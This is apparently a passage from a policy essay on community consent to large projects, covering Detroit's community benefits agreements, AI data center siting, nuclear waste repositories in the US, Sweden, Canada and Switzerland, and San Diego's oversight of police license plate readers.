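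The value of a deal can be hard to judge. The developers of Future of Health, a medical and research project, valued their promised benefits at more than $600 million. The Sugar Law Center, a nonprofit that had campaigned for the stronger version of the ordinance, put the figure closer to $9 million, because the developers' total included existing programs and nonbinding promises. Critics of District Detroit, a $1.5 billion downtown development, compared its $167 million in benefits with $800 million in tax incentives. Chris Jackson, a developer who chaired that project's advisory council, told BridgeDetroit that the "hecklers" were wrong to say the council had failed to use its power, and that nobody in the city had negotiated anything like the deal before.

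Some large projects avoid the process. Axios' *Cracks in community benefits law prompt potential for new change* (2022) describes a $71 million redevelopment that fell just below the threshold. Residents asked the city council to make the developer negotiate anyway, but the council approved $32.7 million in tax incentives without an agreement. A $400 million project that included an Amazon distribution center was also exempt because it received no city tax incentives and the company paid market price for the land.

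Enforcement has been the weakest part of the system. In early 2020 the responsible department had one employee dedicated to monitoring, while the projects negotiated between 2017 and 2021 included more than 375 commitments. The carmaker Stellantis had promised to obey environmental laws when it expanded its Detroit plants. Neighbors were already complaining of fumes and headaches in August 2021, when the department reported that none of the company's commitments was off track. The next month, state inspectors cited the company for the first in a series of air-quality violations.

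The department later marked that commitment "off track," but as of late 2024 its enforcement committee had not referred the company to the city council for punishment. City officials said that developers generally comply and usually correct problems after a warning. But the neighbors breathing the fumes could not enforce the promise themselves, whereas coalition members in Los Angeles could have gone to court.

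### When an agreement represents residents

Saito and Truong report that critics commonly call community benefit agreements either extortion by interest groups or bribes from developers. The first complaint is about holdout and the second is about capture, and a large payment to a neighborhood group could look like either.

A useful test is what the group would lose by saying no. A tenants' union funded by its members' dues would keep its office and staff if it turned a developer down. BUILD, which began with the developer's money and hoped for paid work if the project went ahead, had much more to lose. The band councils were in a similar position once they had signed with Coastal GasLink.

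Who chooses the negotiators also matters. AEG faced a coalition of established organizations in Los Angeles, while Forest City Ratner invited its partners and Detroit's officials appoint most of the negotiators there. A developer who can choose its negotiating partners has little reason to choose the ones most likely to refuse. Appointed negotiators can still bargain hard, though. A self-selected coalition can leave people out, and the one in Los Angeles limited its demands because it included unions whose members wanted the project built.

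The agreement then has to outlast the people who signed it. Detroit's city government will not close down like ACORN, but it may not want to punish a large employer. The safest arrangement would let both the city and residents' groups enforce the terms, as in Los Angeles, and name a replacement for any group that dissolves. It would also fund a monitor from an account the developer does not control. Even then, only the groups that signed would have given their consent. If a developer or a mayor wants to claim that a neighborhood supports a project, its residents should get to vote on the finished terms.

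### AI data centers and secrecy

Communities across the United States now face these choices over data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Data centers need a great deal of land, power and water. In November 2026, Sherry Stout, who works with state and tribal governments at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, told a conference that 632 local governments had taken up the issue that year. Trahant (2026) quotes this figure in *Demanding better conversations about data centers* and argues that no elected official should sign a nondisclosure agreement.

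Such an agreement can stop a mayor from telling residents which company is coming or how much water it will use. If they find out only when the council is about to vote, they cannot give prior or informed consent. Until then, they also cannot organize a coalition like the one in Los Angeles, because they do not know there is anything to negotiate.

Companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. When a developer needs ten adjoining farms, the last owner can ask for far more on learning that the buyer is a wealthy technology company. This justifies keeping the buyer's plans quiet while it acquires land, but not hiding the project's water and power needs from the public once the company has secured the site and wants a permit. Trahant's rule would be simpler to enforce than one that allows secrecy up to that point, though a town might lose some projects because of it.

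A local government can also declare a moratorium, a temporary halt to new permits, while it gathers information. The company then bears the cost of delay, which gives residents some of the leverage the Los Angeles coalition got by threatening to sue. Trahant thinks it is "absolutely fine" for tribes to pause or refuse, but also wants them to discuss what they need from data storage and AI.

Offers of benefits from data center developers raise the same questions as they did in Brooklyn and Detroit. An ordinance like Detroit's counts only city land and city taxes, so it would not cover many data centers if their developers bought private land and got their tax breaks from the state. The company would then decide what benefits, if any, to offer.

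### Indigenous nations for and against

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim than other neighbors under the UN Declaration. In July 2026, Indigenous leaders warned the UN that the rapid growth of AI data centers threatened their rights. *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* (Gabay, 2026) reports concerns about water and inadequate consultation. The unexplained offer to an Ayta farmer at the Pax Silica site was a similar failure to consult.

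In New Mexico, the dispute is over Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data center that the developer BorderPlex is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Ironcloud (2026), in *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers*, accuses BorderPlex of bypassing the standard of prior informed consent. Ironcloud also writes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would not say whether they consult Native nations before they build. Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, who co-edited a law journal issue on prior informed consent in 2004, did not answer when asked whether the standard applied to the company's work.

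Other Indigenous peoples want data centers for the income. Gabay points to an Indigenous-led project planned for a power plant in Alberta. A nation that leads a project can influence its design from the start, whereas one that first hears about it at the permit stage can do little more than object. But leading a project does not guarantee that all the nation's members, or its neighbors, will agree to it, as the Wet'suwet'en dispute showed.

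*Campaign Overview*, by the campaign group Honor the Earth, calls for no data centers on Native land and compares them to the mines and pipelines that Indigenous peoples have long resisted. The comparison is fair where a company builds without asking the nation. But a campaign group has no more authority than a developer to decide for a nation, and under FPIC a nation that wants a data center is entitled to approve it.

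## Nuclear waste sites: what happens when a town or state can say no

A country usually needs only one place to bury the spent fuel from its nuclear reactors, so officials can look for a community that wants to host the site. A pipeline, by contrast, has to cross all the land between its two ends. Most countries with reactors plan to build a repository, a network of tunnels hundreds of meters underground where the fuel would stay permanently. The United States, Sweden and Canada all gave state or local governments some power to refuse a repository, but the countries differed in who could overrule a refusal and how many other sites were available.

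### Nevada's veto

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to find a site for a repository. In 1987 Congress amended the Act so that the department could consider only Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. Nevada's governor could veto the choice, but Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house.

President George W. Bush endorsed the site in February 2002, after 12 years and $6.8 billion of study (PBS, 2002). Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it on April 8. The House of Representatives voted 306 to 117 on May 8 to override the veto. The Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the question, then agreed to the override by voice vote on July 9 (Congressional Research Service, 2002). Bush signed the resolution on July 23, ending the veto after 106 days.

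Nevada kept opposing the project, arguing that water could seep into the tunnels and that earthquakes or volcanoes could break them open. The department applied for a construction license in 2008, but the Obama administration decided that Yucca Mountain was "not a workable option." According to *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*, the administration requested no money for the project for 2011 and tried to withdraw the application in March 2010. A licensing board refused to allow the withdrawal, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review. The project remains stalled.

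Nevada was divided over the project. Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, joined other parties in asking the court to restart the review, while the state government wanted the project ended. The Western Shoshone, who claim the mountain under an 1863 treaty with the United States, had no veto.

The United States still has no permanent place for its nuclear waste. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) counts 80 storage sites, 26 of which no longer have a working reactor. By September 2025 the federal government had paid reactor owners $12.2 billion because it had not taken their spent fuel as promised.

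The override gave Yucca Mountain legal approval, but the project still needed decades of political support and yearly funding from Congress. Nevada only had to wait for a president willing to drop it. The technical disputes might have delayed the repository even without the state's opposition. Because Congress had ruled out every other site in 1987, the department had no alternative site when the project stopped.

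The Trump administration now wants to work with willing states, according to a document described in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026). The Department of Energy has signed memoranda with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho on "campuses" that could make, reprocess or dispose of nuclear fuel. These memoranda do not show that any town in those states has agreed to take the waste. Nevada's two Democratic senators introduced a bill in August to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, which puts them on the same side as the White House, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026).

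### How Östhammar came to accept

Sweden's reactor owners have to dispose of their own waste, which they do through a joint company, SKB. The search for a site began in the 1970s. SKB carried out studies only in municipalities that allowed them, according to *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (Miljödepartementet, 2022), a memorandum from the environment ministry. Eight municipalities allowed preliminary studies in the 1990s. Voters in two of them, Storuman and Malå in the far north, rejected further work in local referendums, and SKB left.

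By 2009 the choice was between Oskarshamn and Östhammar, which both had nuclear power plants and wanted the repository. SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, and applied for permits in 2011. On October 13, 2020, Östhammar's municipal council voted 38 to 7 in favor of the repository, with three abstentions (NucNet, 2020). In a poll earlier that year, 82 percent of respondents supported it.

The municipality gave reasons for the council's vote in the meeting papers, *Kallelse och ärendelista* (Östhammars kommun, 2020). It said a new law had made the state's responsibility for the repository clear, and it relied on the national radiation regulator's expertise on long-term safety.

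Critics thought the council had voted too early. SKB plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters and had recently reported results from an experiment that exposed copper to repository conditions for 20 years. MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* argues that the copper had corroded far more than SKB's safety case assumed. MKG, which reviews nuclear waste plans for Swedish environmental groups, wanted the council to wait until the regulator had examined the results. The government had not yet asked for the council's answer, so waiting would have done little harm.

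Östhammar's veto was strong but not absolute. Swedish law lets the government approve a waste facility against a municipality's will if the facility is extremely important to the nation, no other site is better, and no other municipality that would probably accept it has a suitable site. The government would have found it hard to use this exception against Östhammar as long as Oskarshamn was also willing, so having two candidates protected the veto as well as the project.

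The government approved the repository in January 2022, and the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision the next year. SKB received its environmental permit in October 2024, according to Nacka tingsrätt's *Mark- och miljödomstolen ger tillstånd till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle* (2024). SKB has begun work on the surface, but it cannot dig the repository until the regulator approves its safety report. ANS's *Sweden’s SKB awards early contract for repository construction* puts the expected opening in the mid-2030s. Finland, where the host municipality also had a veto and did not use it, is further ahead. Posiva, the company in charge, announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) that the government had granted an operating license in October 2026.

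### What Sweden paid for

The payments to the two municipalities were unusual because the one not chosen as the site got more. Östhammar and Oskarshamn proposed the arrangement themselves, according to *Nyhetsblad* (2016), a newsletter from Kärnavfallsrådet, the government's advisory council on nuclear waste. SKB would fund investments in areas such as roads, training and energy, which should create 1.5 to 2 billion kronor in value (the upper figure was worth about $240 million at the time).

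The parties reached a preliminary agreement before SKB chose the site. Under the final terms, Oskarshamn gets about 75 percent of the value of the investments and Östhammar gets 25 percent, although Oskarshamn will host only the plant that seals the fuel in canisters. Östhammar's share would be at most 500 million kronor, or about 22,000 kronor for each of its 22,400 residents. Some of the investments come before SKB has all its permits and the rest come after, so both municipalities still had something to gain from saying yes.

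Reactor owners pay fees into a national Nuclear Waste Fund, which a state agency administers. The fund covers some of the municipalities' costs for independently reviewing SKB's plans and informing residents. From 2005 to 2017, environmental groups could also apply for up to 2.5 million kronor a year per group, with a yearly limit of 3.5 million for all groups together. In *Östhammar and the Repository* (2024), Östhammar's mayor, Sjöberg, lists outside money for staff and for educating politicians among the keys to the municipality's role.

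This system kept SKB from deciding which of its critics got paid, but the state could still withhold the money. When SKB published its research program in 2019, Östhammar declined to comment on it because the authorities had refused to fund the work. The environmental groups' access to the fund had ended by the time the copper results came out. In 2022 the environment ministry proposed restoring their access, since the safety reviews would continue for decades.

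### Canada's volunteers

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a nonprofit funded by the nuclear industry, began looking for a site in 2010. It asked communities to volunteer, and 22 did. They could withdraw at any point until they signed a final agreement, and NWMO offered them money to hire their own experts. By 2020 it had narrowed the list to two areas in Ontario. One was around Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people in the northwest, and the other was South Bruce, a farming municipality in the south. For each site, NWMO also wanted the agreement of the First Nation whose territory included it.

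The communities decided in different ways. Ignace polled its residents, 77 percent of the 640 who took part said yes, and the council then accepted in July 2024. South Bruce held a formal referendum that October, in which 51 percent voted yes, a margin of 78 votes. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted yes in November. Later that month, NWMO chose the site between the nation and Ignace. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose agreement the South Bruce site needed, had not voted.

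Ignace's agreement promised the township about C$170 million over some 80 years, or a little over C$2 million a year. NWMO is also putting C$50 million into a visitor and research center there, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026).

Wabigoon Lake said that its members had agreed only to the next phase of environmental and technical study, not to the repository itself. That phase is now under political pressure. Law (2026) reports in *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project* that in June 2026 the federal government proposed treating the repository as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act, which could speed up approval of the C$26 billion project. We the Nuclear Free North's *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) argues that the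 designation would guarantee approval even without proof that the repository is safe.

Federal regulators were still reviewing the project in November, so its approval is not settled. But a community that agrees to further study relies on someone being able to reject the project if the results are bad. If the government promises approval before the results are known, it changes what the community agreed to.

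Neighbors also objected. In October the city council of Dryden asked the government not to give the project the special status, according to ANS's *Canada* (2026). The Eagle Lake First Nation had gone to court soon after the site was announced because NWMO had not accepted it as a host. A community that volunteers gives its own consent, but someone still has to decide how close a neighbor must be for its consent to matter too.

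### How long a town can change its mind

FAO's rule that a people can withdraw consent at any stage is difficult to apply to a repository. SKB expects to finish sealing the tunnels around 2100, about 70 years after the start of construction. Östhammar's veto applied only to the government's approval in 2022. The municipality has no veto over the safety reviews that follow, and the law doesn't clearly define its role in them.

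A 2026 Swedish government bill would limit when a municipality can withdraw its consent to a plan for nuclear facilities. Under the new approval process, the government would first adopt a plan for an area and then approve a particular facility. A municipality's consent to the plan would last five years, and the government would have to ask again if it had not adopted the plan by then. After the government adopted the plan, the municipality could no longer withdraw its consent, but it could refuse a later application or appeal an environmental permit. The municipality of Varberg wanted to be able to change its mind after agreeing, while the government wanted the process to be efficient and predictable.

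The government has a point, because a community that can withdraw late in a project can hold out for a large payment. Suppose a company has spent $5 billion on tunnels and would have to spend the same again to start elsewhere. A town that could cancel the project at that stage could demand almost $5 billion to let it continue, and few companies would start digging on those terms.

But a town that can never reconsider bears all the risk of bad news after the vote. A reasonable compromise would let a community withdraw freely until construction starts. After that, it should get a new vote only if the regulator finds that the safety case has seriously worsened. This would have addressed much of MKG's complaint in Östhammar without letting the council reopen the deal whenever it wanted more money.

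### Whether payment makes people more willing

An offer of money can also reduce support. The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a leading candidate for a repository for low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. In 1993 interviewers asked 305 people in the region whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8 percent said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community each year, and acceptance fell to 24.6 percent.

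The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee analyzed the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Different respondents had been offered $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, but the larger amounts did not win significantly more support. They concluded that the money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Someone who might accept the burden because the country has to put the site somewhere may see the request as a poor business deal once the government offers to pay.

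Other explanations are possible. People might have taken a large payment as a sign that the repository was more dangerous than officials admitted. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this by asking people whether they saw a link between the payment and the risk, and only 6 percent did. That is evidence against this explanation, but people do not always know why they changed their minds. Respondents might also have refused in order to get a higher offer, but when the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person switched to yes.

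These checks don't solve a problem with the survey's design. Interviewers asked everyone the question first without an offer of money, then with one. No comparison group heard the question twice without an offer, so some people may have changed their answer just because they were asked again. People can also sound public-spirited in an interview without giving anything up.

Later evidence gives partial support. The researchers repeated the survey in six communities in northeastern Switzerland that were candidates for another repository, and acceptance fell from 41 to 27 percent when residents were offered compensation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in which some Israeli day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups increased at those centers and stayed high after the fines ended. This shows that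 a price can weaken a sense of obligation, although being late for a child is very different from living near nuclear waste.

In 1994, after the developer had offered compensation, the people of Wolfenschiessen voted to accept the repository, so the money did not stop the village from agreeing. But the village's agreement was not enough, because voters in the surrounding canton, Nidwalden, narrowly rejected the project in 1995 and rejected a smaller version in 2002. Switzerland then passed a nuclear energy law that took away the cantons' veto.

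The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. *Compensating for Public Harms* (Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber, 2002) found that people often prefer public goods to cash as compensation for a harm to their whole community. Sweden's payments for roads and training fit this finding better than a yearly check to each resident would have. The municipalities also proposed the agreement that led to these payments, which makes the payments look less like a bribe.

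### The arithmetic of holdout

The number of communities that have to agree can matter more than how willing each one is. Suppose a project needs the agreement of 20 communities, roughly the number of elected councils along the Coastal GasLink route. If each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent.

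Now suppose eight towns are suitable for a repository, and each independently has only a 25 percent chance of agreeing. The project fails only if all eight refuse. The chance of that is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10 percent, so the project has about a 90 percent chance of finding a site.

| Whose agreement the project needs | Chance that each agrees | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 communities | 90% | 12% |
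| The only candidate town | 25% | 25% |
| Any one of eight towns | 25% | 90% |
| Any one of eight towns, plus a second authority at the same site | 25% for the town, 50% for the second authority | 66% |

The case with only one candidate site resembles Yucca Mountain after 1987. Canada and Switzerland are closer to the case in which several authorities can veto each site. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) wanted both a municipality and a First Nation to agree, and a Swiss canton could reject a site that a village had accepted. Each additional authority with a veto at every site reduces the benefit of having several sites.

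Real communities also influence each other. News of a leak at a foreign repository could turn all eight towns against the idea at once. In the extreme case where the eight always gave the same answer, the chance of success would fall to 25 percent, the same as with one candidate. For the 20 communities that must all agree, always giving the same answer would instead raise the project's chance from 12 to 90 percent.

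Volunteering also makes it harder to hold out for a high price. Suppose a project would earn $100 million but needs the consent of all 20 communities, and each asks for $6 million. The total is $120 million, so the project fails even though every community would have accepted less. A town competing with seven others has much less power to hold out, because the developer can go elsewhere.

This solution does not work for a pipeline, because one gap makes the rest useless. A pipeline can sometimes go around a community, as the Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs proposed, but then it needs the agreement of whoever lives on the new route. A nationwide system, including an AI system, has the same problem if it has to cover everyone to work. If it can work without the places that refuse, each place can decide for itself without holding up the others.

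### Volunteers who need the money

When towns compete to host a site, one that badly needs jobs will usually accept worse terms than a rich one, so a search for volunteers may lead to the poorest places or to those that already depend on the nuclear industry. MKG describes Östhammar as heavily reliant on nuclear jobs, and the power plant and SKB are two of the municipality's largest private employers. SKB has also supported local sports and culture. A council in that position may find it hard to refuse, much like the Brooklyn groups that depended on a developer's money. Ignace had no reactor, but it was a small, remote township that had lost its mining jobs.

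The reply is that a town's decision can still count when the town needs the money. Östhammar has low unemployment, according to Sjöberg, and its residents had lived beside a nuclear plant for 40 years when the council voted. They may have accepted the repository because they understood the industry better than people elsewhere. Much of the waste is already stored near towns that never agreed to keep it permanently. Refusing Ignace's offer because the township is poor would protect it from a risk it was willing to take without reducing its poverty.

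Poor communities do refuse. Storuman and Malå were remote and needed jobs, but their voters still turned SKB away. They could refuse because SKB could look elsewhere and the government did not force them to accept. Peru's communities had no legal right to refuse, so many bargained instead.

The best protection is to make refusal affordable. Sweden came close by settling the payments before SKB chose a site and giving the larger share to the municipality that was not chosen. A country could go further by paying every community that completes the studies, whatever its answer, and adding a smaller bonus for the host. The money would then compensate towns for the time they spent considering the project, and a poor town could refuse and still keep most of the money.

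## San Diego: local control of police cameras and license plate readers

Installing police cameras is much easier to reverse than burying nuclear waste, because a city can switch the cameras off in a day. San Diego shut down one network of streetlight cameras in 2020 and another in November 2026. Between the two shutdowns, it passed a surveillance ordinance that requires public review and a city council vote before police acquire or use a surveillance technology.

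The second network had 500 cameras with license plate readers. A reader records the plate, make, model and color of every vehicle in view, plus details such as bumper stickers, and stores them in a database that police can search, according to *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026). PANA, a local group that works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the readers, reposted the article from the San Diego Union-Tribune. The readers came from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that says more than 5,000 American communities use its products.

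### How a surveillance ordinance works

Civil liberties advocates began a national campaign for these laws in 2016, called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. More than 20 places have passed such a law, according to Southerland's law article *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*.

The current rules of San Diego's TRUST Ordinance are in the City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024). A department that wants a new technology must first write an impact report and a use policy. The impact report explains how the technology works, where it would go, what it costs, how it could harm civil liberties and which alternatives the department considered. The use policy sets legally enforceable rules on who may search the data, how long the city keeps it and which outsiders may see it. The department must also hold a public meeting in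 every council district where it would use the technology.

Both documents then go to the Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and community members. The board can recommend approval, ask for changes or object, but the city council decides. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties will be protected, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. Each year afterward, the department reports on how it used the technology, whom it shared data with and what residents complained about. The board advises again, and the council can keep, change or withdraw its approval.

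In the terms used for Indigenous peoples, the board's review is consultation rather than consent. The council has the power to refuse a camera, so residents who oppose one have to persuade five of its nine members, or six if the mayor vetoes the decision.

San Diego's deadlines are better for opponents than those in the new Philippine guidelines, which can treat an official's silence as approval. If San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board does nothing for 90 days, the department still needs the council's vote. If the council takes up a technology the city already uses and does not approve it within four meetings, the city must stop using it, according to the board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026).

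People can also sue if the city surveils them in serious violation of the ordinance or a use policy, but they must first give the city 30 days to fix the problem. They can recover at least $1,000. The city will also pay up to $15,000 of their legal fees, but few lawyers would take on a long case against a city for that amount.

### From traffic sensors to police cameras

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on "smart" streetlights. The city's Sustainability Department promoted them as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic and parking. The streetlights also contained cameras, which police did not notice for more than a year, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), another reposted Union-Tribune article. In 2018 police began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage also helped convict a sheriff's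 deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

The council had approved the cameras as a traffic system, and nobody had asked residents about police use. Privacy, civil rights and immigrant groups formed the TRUST SD Coalition to oppose that use. In September 2020 Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras off until the city had an ordinance to govern them, Cities Today reported. Three years later, the city was still paying around $1 million a year for the switched-off network.

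The ordinance took about two years to write, and police asked for changes at the last minute. In June 2022 the council voted 5 to 4 for amendments from Councilmember Raul Campillo that capped legal fees and exempted city employees assigned to federal task forces. The San Diego Reader reported that the exemption was meant to protect ongoing investigations. Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate from Oakland, thought it was narrow enough not to derail the law. But it also meant the annual reports would leave out those employees' work for federal agencies, which became a much bigger worry once the Trump administration stepped up immigration enforcement. The council passed the ordinance unanimously that August, with the support of more than 30 organizations, Gizmodo reported.

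### The board's objections and the council's votes

The board first met in March 2023, and a month later police sent it their plan for new streetlight cameras with plate readers. The board responded with 111 questions. Hofer's *San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board Needs a Re-Set* (2023) reports that police said the law barred them from releasing some documents and that they did not have to answer every question. On June 22, all six members present voted to reject the plan (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, *Minutes of Meeting*, 2023).

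The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board gave its reasons in the draft memo it adopted, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*. Police had not named the company that would supply the plate readers, so the board could not check whether that company shared data with immigration authorities. The plan also lacked any measure of success. The council district with the second-lowest number of crimes was due to get the third-highest number of devices, and police had not clearly explained why.

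The complaint about the missing company points to a problem in the ordinance. Departments must consult the board before they ask companies for proposals, when they may not yet know which company they will choose. Consulting early makes consent prior but can make it less informed. A second review of the finished contract would help, but the ordinance now lets the city skip that review for contracts under an approved use policy, unless they expand what the technology can do.

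On August 1, 2023, the council approved the cameras by 7 votes to 2 and the plate readers by 6 to 3, according to the Times of San Diego. On September 29, without seeking competing bids, the city signed a contract with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras. Flock supplied the readers under the same contract. The board did not agree on a memo about the contract until November.

The council also weakened the ordinance. In the summer of 2023 it postponed the deadline for reviewing existing technologies by three years, to September 2026. StateScoop reported that the mayor's office had counted more than 300 of these technologies, including Google Maps and software for sending newsletters. Trimming that list made sense, but in January 2024 the council voted 6 to 2 to also exempt police databases and security cameras on city property, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security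 cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). One of the exempt databases was open to US Customs and Border Protection. Campillo added another exemption for software that police use to analyze data from approved technologies.

Police used that last exemption in December 2025, when they signed up for a free one-year trial of Flock Nova, a platform that combines police records, video, emergency calls and data from other agencies. They decided that it counted as analysis software and skipped the review. The board learned about the contract from a reporter, who had obtained it through a public records request, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Police said they had never switched Nova on, no longer planned to, and would not have connected it to the plate readers. Even so, a department that decides for itself what is exempt can avoid review, much as Bolivian officials avoided a consultation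 by reclassifying a gas plant.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board had meanwhile reviewed the plate readers again. Its November memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025* (2025), found that neither police nor Flock was complying with the ordinance. The board advised the council to stop using the readers until police fixed several problems. One was that the city could not practically check for itself whether outsiders had seen the data on Flock's servers, so the board wanted Flock to certify in writing that none had.

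A week later, a council committee voted unanimously not to follow the advice, ABC 10 News reported. On December 9, the full council voted 5 to 3, with one abstention, to keep the license plate readers, after hours of public comment that mostly opposed them. Police had tightened their auditing and data-sharing rules, and supporters on the council thought those changes were enough.

### The vote to end the contract

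The license plate readers lost their council majority within a year. In October 2026, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support, and a four-member committee voted unanimously to drop them. Committee member Kent Lee had voted to keep them in 2025. Opponents now had five votes, enough to end the program but one too few to override a veto by Mayor Todd Gloria, who wanted to keep it.

Then news broke that the police department's internal affairs unit had used the readers to track one of its own officers and a domestic violence victim. The unit was investigating an allegedly inappropriate relationship between the two, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Police said they had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that their policy allowed it. Investigating an officer accused of exploiting a victim is a proper aim,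 but the police had also tracked the victim they were supposed to protect. Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, two of the readers' main defenders on the council, withdrew their support. Gloria announced that he would not issue a veto.

On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end the Flock contract and withdraw permission for the plate readers. It voted 5 to 2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras, but it allowed police to keep dozens of other surveillance technologies.

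By noon the next day, only the two administrators closing down the system still had access to it. Police kept the records they had already saved as evidence, and the city arranged with Flock to delete the rest. Flock had disconnected its service by November 20. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no charge, and the city expects them to be gone by February 1, 2027, according to Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*.

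### Oakland keeps its readers

Oakland has a similar ordinance and an older advisory body, the Privacy Advisory Commission, which Hofer chaired. The commission began reviewing the police department's plate readers in March 2019. In February 2021 it recommended a two-year ban, largely because police had not carried out audits, recorded requests for data or filed annual reports. It also found that police kept plate records for two years, although they made most searches within 48 hours of collecting a record. Hofer sued the city that year for breaking its own law, and police continued to use the readers during the case.

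In December 2025 Oakland's council voted 7 to 1 to authorize a $2.25 million contract with Flock covering nearly 300 cameras, but city officials still had to sign it. They had not done so by August 24, 2026, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), an interview with a local blogger who covers council meetings. The blogger guessed that the city was still using the cameras under an agreement with the state highway patrol. Without the new contract, the city could not start an expansion that police had called essential, which included 40 to 50 cameras that can turn and zoom. The council had not publicly discussed the delay.

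Oakland's ordinance produced information that drivers could not have discovered by looking at a camera on a pole. The annual report for 2025 showed that the readers had recorded plates about 638 million times, or roughly 1.7 million times a day. It also showed that police had let dozens of other agencies, some outside California, search the records after filling in an online form. Opponents can use the report's figures if they ask the council to cancel its authorization.

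### What the ordinances have achieved elsewhere

An early review, Fidler's (2020) *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found active oversight in seven of the first 14 places to adopt such rules and none in four. Two others had adopted their rules too recently to judge, and the records for Nashville were unclear. The four inactive places were mostly small, so their police may have had little that needed review.

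Fidler was more worried about secrecy agreements, in which a company makes police promise not to discuss its product. Only three of the 14 places banned them, and two more required police to publish them. San Diego's later ordinance voids any secrecy agreement that conflicts with it and requires the city to disclose the others as far as the law permits.

Southerland looked more closely at Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco, and found two benefits. One was transparency. Through Seattle's review, the public learned that the transportation department was tracking people and cars through their devices' WiFi signals. The other was a way to stop particular tools. Oakland's commission discovered a crime-prediction feature inside another product, and the council banned predictive policing. A plan to pay for cameras in Oakland's Chinatown failed after the commission refused to support it,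 and the money went to street lighting.

Both benefits depend on police following the law. A Seattle detective who used Clearview AI's face recognition software without any review received only a reprimand. Councils can also ignore their advisers without giving a reason. In San Francisco, seven of the eight advisory board members worked for the city, so the agencies under review were largely advising on themselves. Similarly, the Philippine state both licenses mines and certifies consent to them. A board of the people most affected, like the welfare recipients who advised Amsterdam on a fraud algorithm, would be more independent.

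Some activists think the laws do more harm than good. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, wants police surveillance abolished, and Southerland takes its criticism seriously. If a city can answer every complaint by pointing to a public process, that process may protect the cameras from removal. San Diego fit this description well up to 2025, since the council held hearings, received two negative recommendations and kept the readers each time. Southerland still favors using the laws, partly because they give opponents information and a place to fight, and the 2026 vote supports that view.

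### The case for the cameras

Police Chief Scott Wahl said in October 2026 that the license plate readers had helped in more than 900 cases, including kidnappings and murders. About a year earlier, police said they had helped in more than 600 investigations, over 420 arrests and the recovery of $5.8 million in stolen property, Tamrat reported in the Voice & Viewpoint newspaper. The department, which was short of officers, said the readers let its existing officers do more.

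Relatives of crime victims and local business leaders asked the council to approve the system in 2023. Gloria argued that the earlier cameras had cleared innocent people as well as catching guilty ones. In nearby El Cajon, police using Flock readers helped catch, within minutes, two suspects in a car stolen during a violent robbery.

The city had approved about $5 million for Flock's services over five years. If it spent the money evenly, it had paid about $3 million by the time Wahl gave the figure of 900 cases, or roughly $3,300 a case. That would be cheap if police could have solved none of the 900 without the readers, but "helped" could mean anything from identifying a murderer to confirming what a witness had already said. If detectives would have solved 700 of the cases anyway, the readers led to 200 more solved cases, at $15,000 each.

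The board noted that police had counted 11 homicides in which the readers assisted but had not given the total number of homicides. It asked for the rate of solved cases before and after the readers arrived. That comparison would show whether the readers help solve crimes, but nobody has published it. Oakland's commission reviewed the individual uses of that city's readers in 2021 and found only one that was instrumental in solving a crime. That finding concerned an older system, and the commission was already at odds with the police, so it does not show that San Diego's readers were useless.

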